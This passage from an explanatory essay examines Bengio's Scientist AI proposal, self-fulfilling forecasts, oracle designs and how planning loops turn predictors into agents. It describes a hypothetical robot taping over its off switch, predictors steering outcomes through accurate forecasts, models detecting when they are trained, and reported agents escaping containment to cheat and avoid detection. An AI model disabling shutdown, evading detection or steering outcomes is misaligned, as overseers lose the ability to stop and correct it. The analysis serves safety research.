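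The July 2026 paper contains theory and proposed experiments but no experimental results. It lists requirements for contextualisation without giving a finished algorithm. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed. But these are large changes, because the plan is to train the Predictor without starting from an existing language model.

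LawZero has run experiments on other organisations' models. In one study listed on its research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights as the models read one sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This finding is relevant to the risk that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but the study doesn't test Scientist AI's design.

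Critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. A guardrail might not need to be as capable as the system it checks, but it would have to analyze that system's plans well enough to predict the harm they could cause.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose depositors trust a system's published forecasts of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the actual chance is 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the actual chance rises to 95%.

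| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 30% | 5% | No |
| 70% | 95% | No |
| 95% | 95% | Yes |

Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both accurate, and they have the same expected loss (about 0.20 with the logarithmic loss used to train language models). Accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should publish, even though publishing one of them would probably ruin the bank.

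A run on the bank that made failure 99% certain would be worse, but it would make the outcome easier to predict. An accurate forecast of 99% would then have an expected loss of only 0.06. If developers trained the system on the results of its published forecasts, they would be rewarding it for causing the run. Ordinary text prediction avoids this incentive because its training text is fixed.

A system can also steer events through a series of accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the published chance of "up" is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true chance. A predictor could give "up" a 75% chance whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above 10. Every forecast would be correct, but the number would drift towards 10 and stay near it.

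A Predictor that treated the two directions symmetrically couldn't steer towards 10 without an equal pull towards −10, but it could still hold the number near 0. The design also requires this symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces.

**Choosing among accurate forecasts.** Scientist AI would calculate the effect of publishing each possible forecast and look for those that would remain accurate. If there were several, a separate program would choose one by a rule that people could inspect, such as preferring the least harmful. In the bank example, it would publish 5%. People could see how the forecast was chosen, but the system would have to predict the public's reaction correctly, and sometimes no forecast would be accurate. For example, if the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 50% or more, the chance of failure might be 2% with a rescue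 and 90% without one. The program would then publish the forecast with the smallest error, about 49%, although the real chance of failure would be 90%.

**Counterfactual oracles.** Stuart Armstrong proposed asking an AI system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A random device hides, say, one answer in 100, and training uses only the hidden answers, once the real outcomes are known. Since nobody reads those answers, the system can't improve its score by influencing people. But its forecasts may be wrong when people do read them. If a bank had a 60% chance of failing without a forecast, publishing "60%" would start a run and raise the chance to 95%. Hiding an answer also doesn't prevent influence if another copy of the system publishes the same forecast.

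**Conditional predictions.** In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues propose telling the model what circumstances to assume when it makes a prediction. Someone could ask how likely a bank is to fail if no AI forecast is published, or request the safety research that people would write in a particular situation. The condition has to rule out dangerous sources, because a model asked for a brilliant research paper from 2060 may predict that a superintelligent AI would write it, and produce what that AI would write.

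Conditional predictions can also mislead. Banks that receive rescue money are usually in trouble, so a model might predict that a bank is more likely to fail if it receives the money, even though the money helps. People need to know the effect of giving the money, which is a causal question. Predictions about options that nobody chooses are also hard to check. If a system predicts that plan A has a 90% chance of failing and plan B only 20%, people will choose B and may never learn that A was better.

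### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

Suppose the designers of the kitchen robot have a perfectly honest predictor. They write a program that lists possible actions, asks how likely each is to get water to the person within ten minutes, and carries out the one with the highest probability. It then repeats the process. The person sometimes switches the robot off on the way, so the predictor gives these answers:

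| Action | Chance that the water arrives in time |
|---|---|
| Carry the cup round the chair | 90% |
| Ask the person to move the chair first | 94% |
| Tape over the off switch, then carry the cup | 96% |

The program tapes over the off switch. The predictor has answered every question correctly and has no goal of its own. The goal comes from the question and from the rule that selects the highest answer. Shah makes the same point about a program that only proves logical statements. It becomes part of a goal-directed system if somebody asks it which action would maximise a quantity and then acts on the answer.

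If the program instead used the predictor to predict what a careful helper would do next, the robot would probably leave the switch alone. Two programs can therefore use the same predictor and produce agents with very different risks.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor is not, and they would use the guardrail to check the system's actions. The guardrail would stop the robot only if the designers' description of harm included interfering with the off switch. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, but a wide search would tend to find the gaps in that definition, as it does with a learned cost.

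### Do instrumental goals depend on the training route?

The robot taped over its switch even though nobody had rewarded it for staying on. The usual argument for instrumental goals applies to any system that chooses actions by their effect on an outcome, however it was trained. Training does affect whether a system comes to choose actions this way.

| Route | When the argument applies |
|---|---|
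| Reinforcement learning | When training produces a policy that pursues distant outcomes, which is more likely if designers reward success on long, varied tasks |
| Imitation learning | When the system has learned to pursue the demonstrators' aims, and not just to copy their actions |
| Text prediction | When the model produces a character with long-term aims and a program carries out that character's decisions |
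| Own actions without reward | When someone requests a distant outcome and the records show what helps to reach it |
| Planning with a world model | Whenever the planner, or the critic that guides it, looks far enough ahead |
| Selection from learned concepts | When the chosen concept describes a lasting state of the world, such as human flourishing |

The argument is weaker for systems that look only a short way ahead, because a resource takes time to make up for the effort of acquiring it. Suppose the robot makes six deliveries an hour, and that spending an hour hiding a spare battery would prevent interruptions that would stop 5% of its later deliveries. In an eight-hour day, it would lose six deliveries by hiding the battery and save about two. Hiding the battery increases its total deliveries only if it looks more than 21 hours ahead.

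A short horizon offers much less protection when the instrumental action is quick and easy. Taping over the switch took only a few seconds, so it was worthwhile even for a ten-minute task. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes real AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents suggest that an agent doesn't need a long-term plan to break out of its restrictions.

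The argument also fails if the system can't represent or carry out the instrumental action. Stockfish looks many moves ahead and captures pieces because doing so helps it win, which is instrumental behaviour within the game. But its world model contains only a chessboard, so it can't consider acquiring another computer or preventing its own shutdown. A language-model agent with internet access can consider such actions.

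A system has less reason to gather resources for a goal it can finish, such as putting a cup on a table, than for one that never ends. Once the cup is there, the system has nothing more to gain. But a planner that maximises its probability of success may still take extreme measures to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%. SatisfIA's planner aims for a set target instead.

Short-term systems can also pursue long-term outcomes together. In Shah's example of AI services, each service works for only an hour but leaves instructions for the next. If the first plan includes securing a power supply, later services could spend months carrying it out, even though none of them looks more than an hour ahead.
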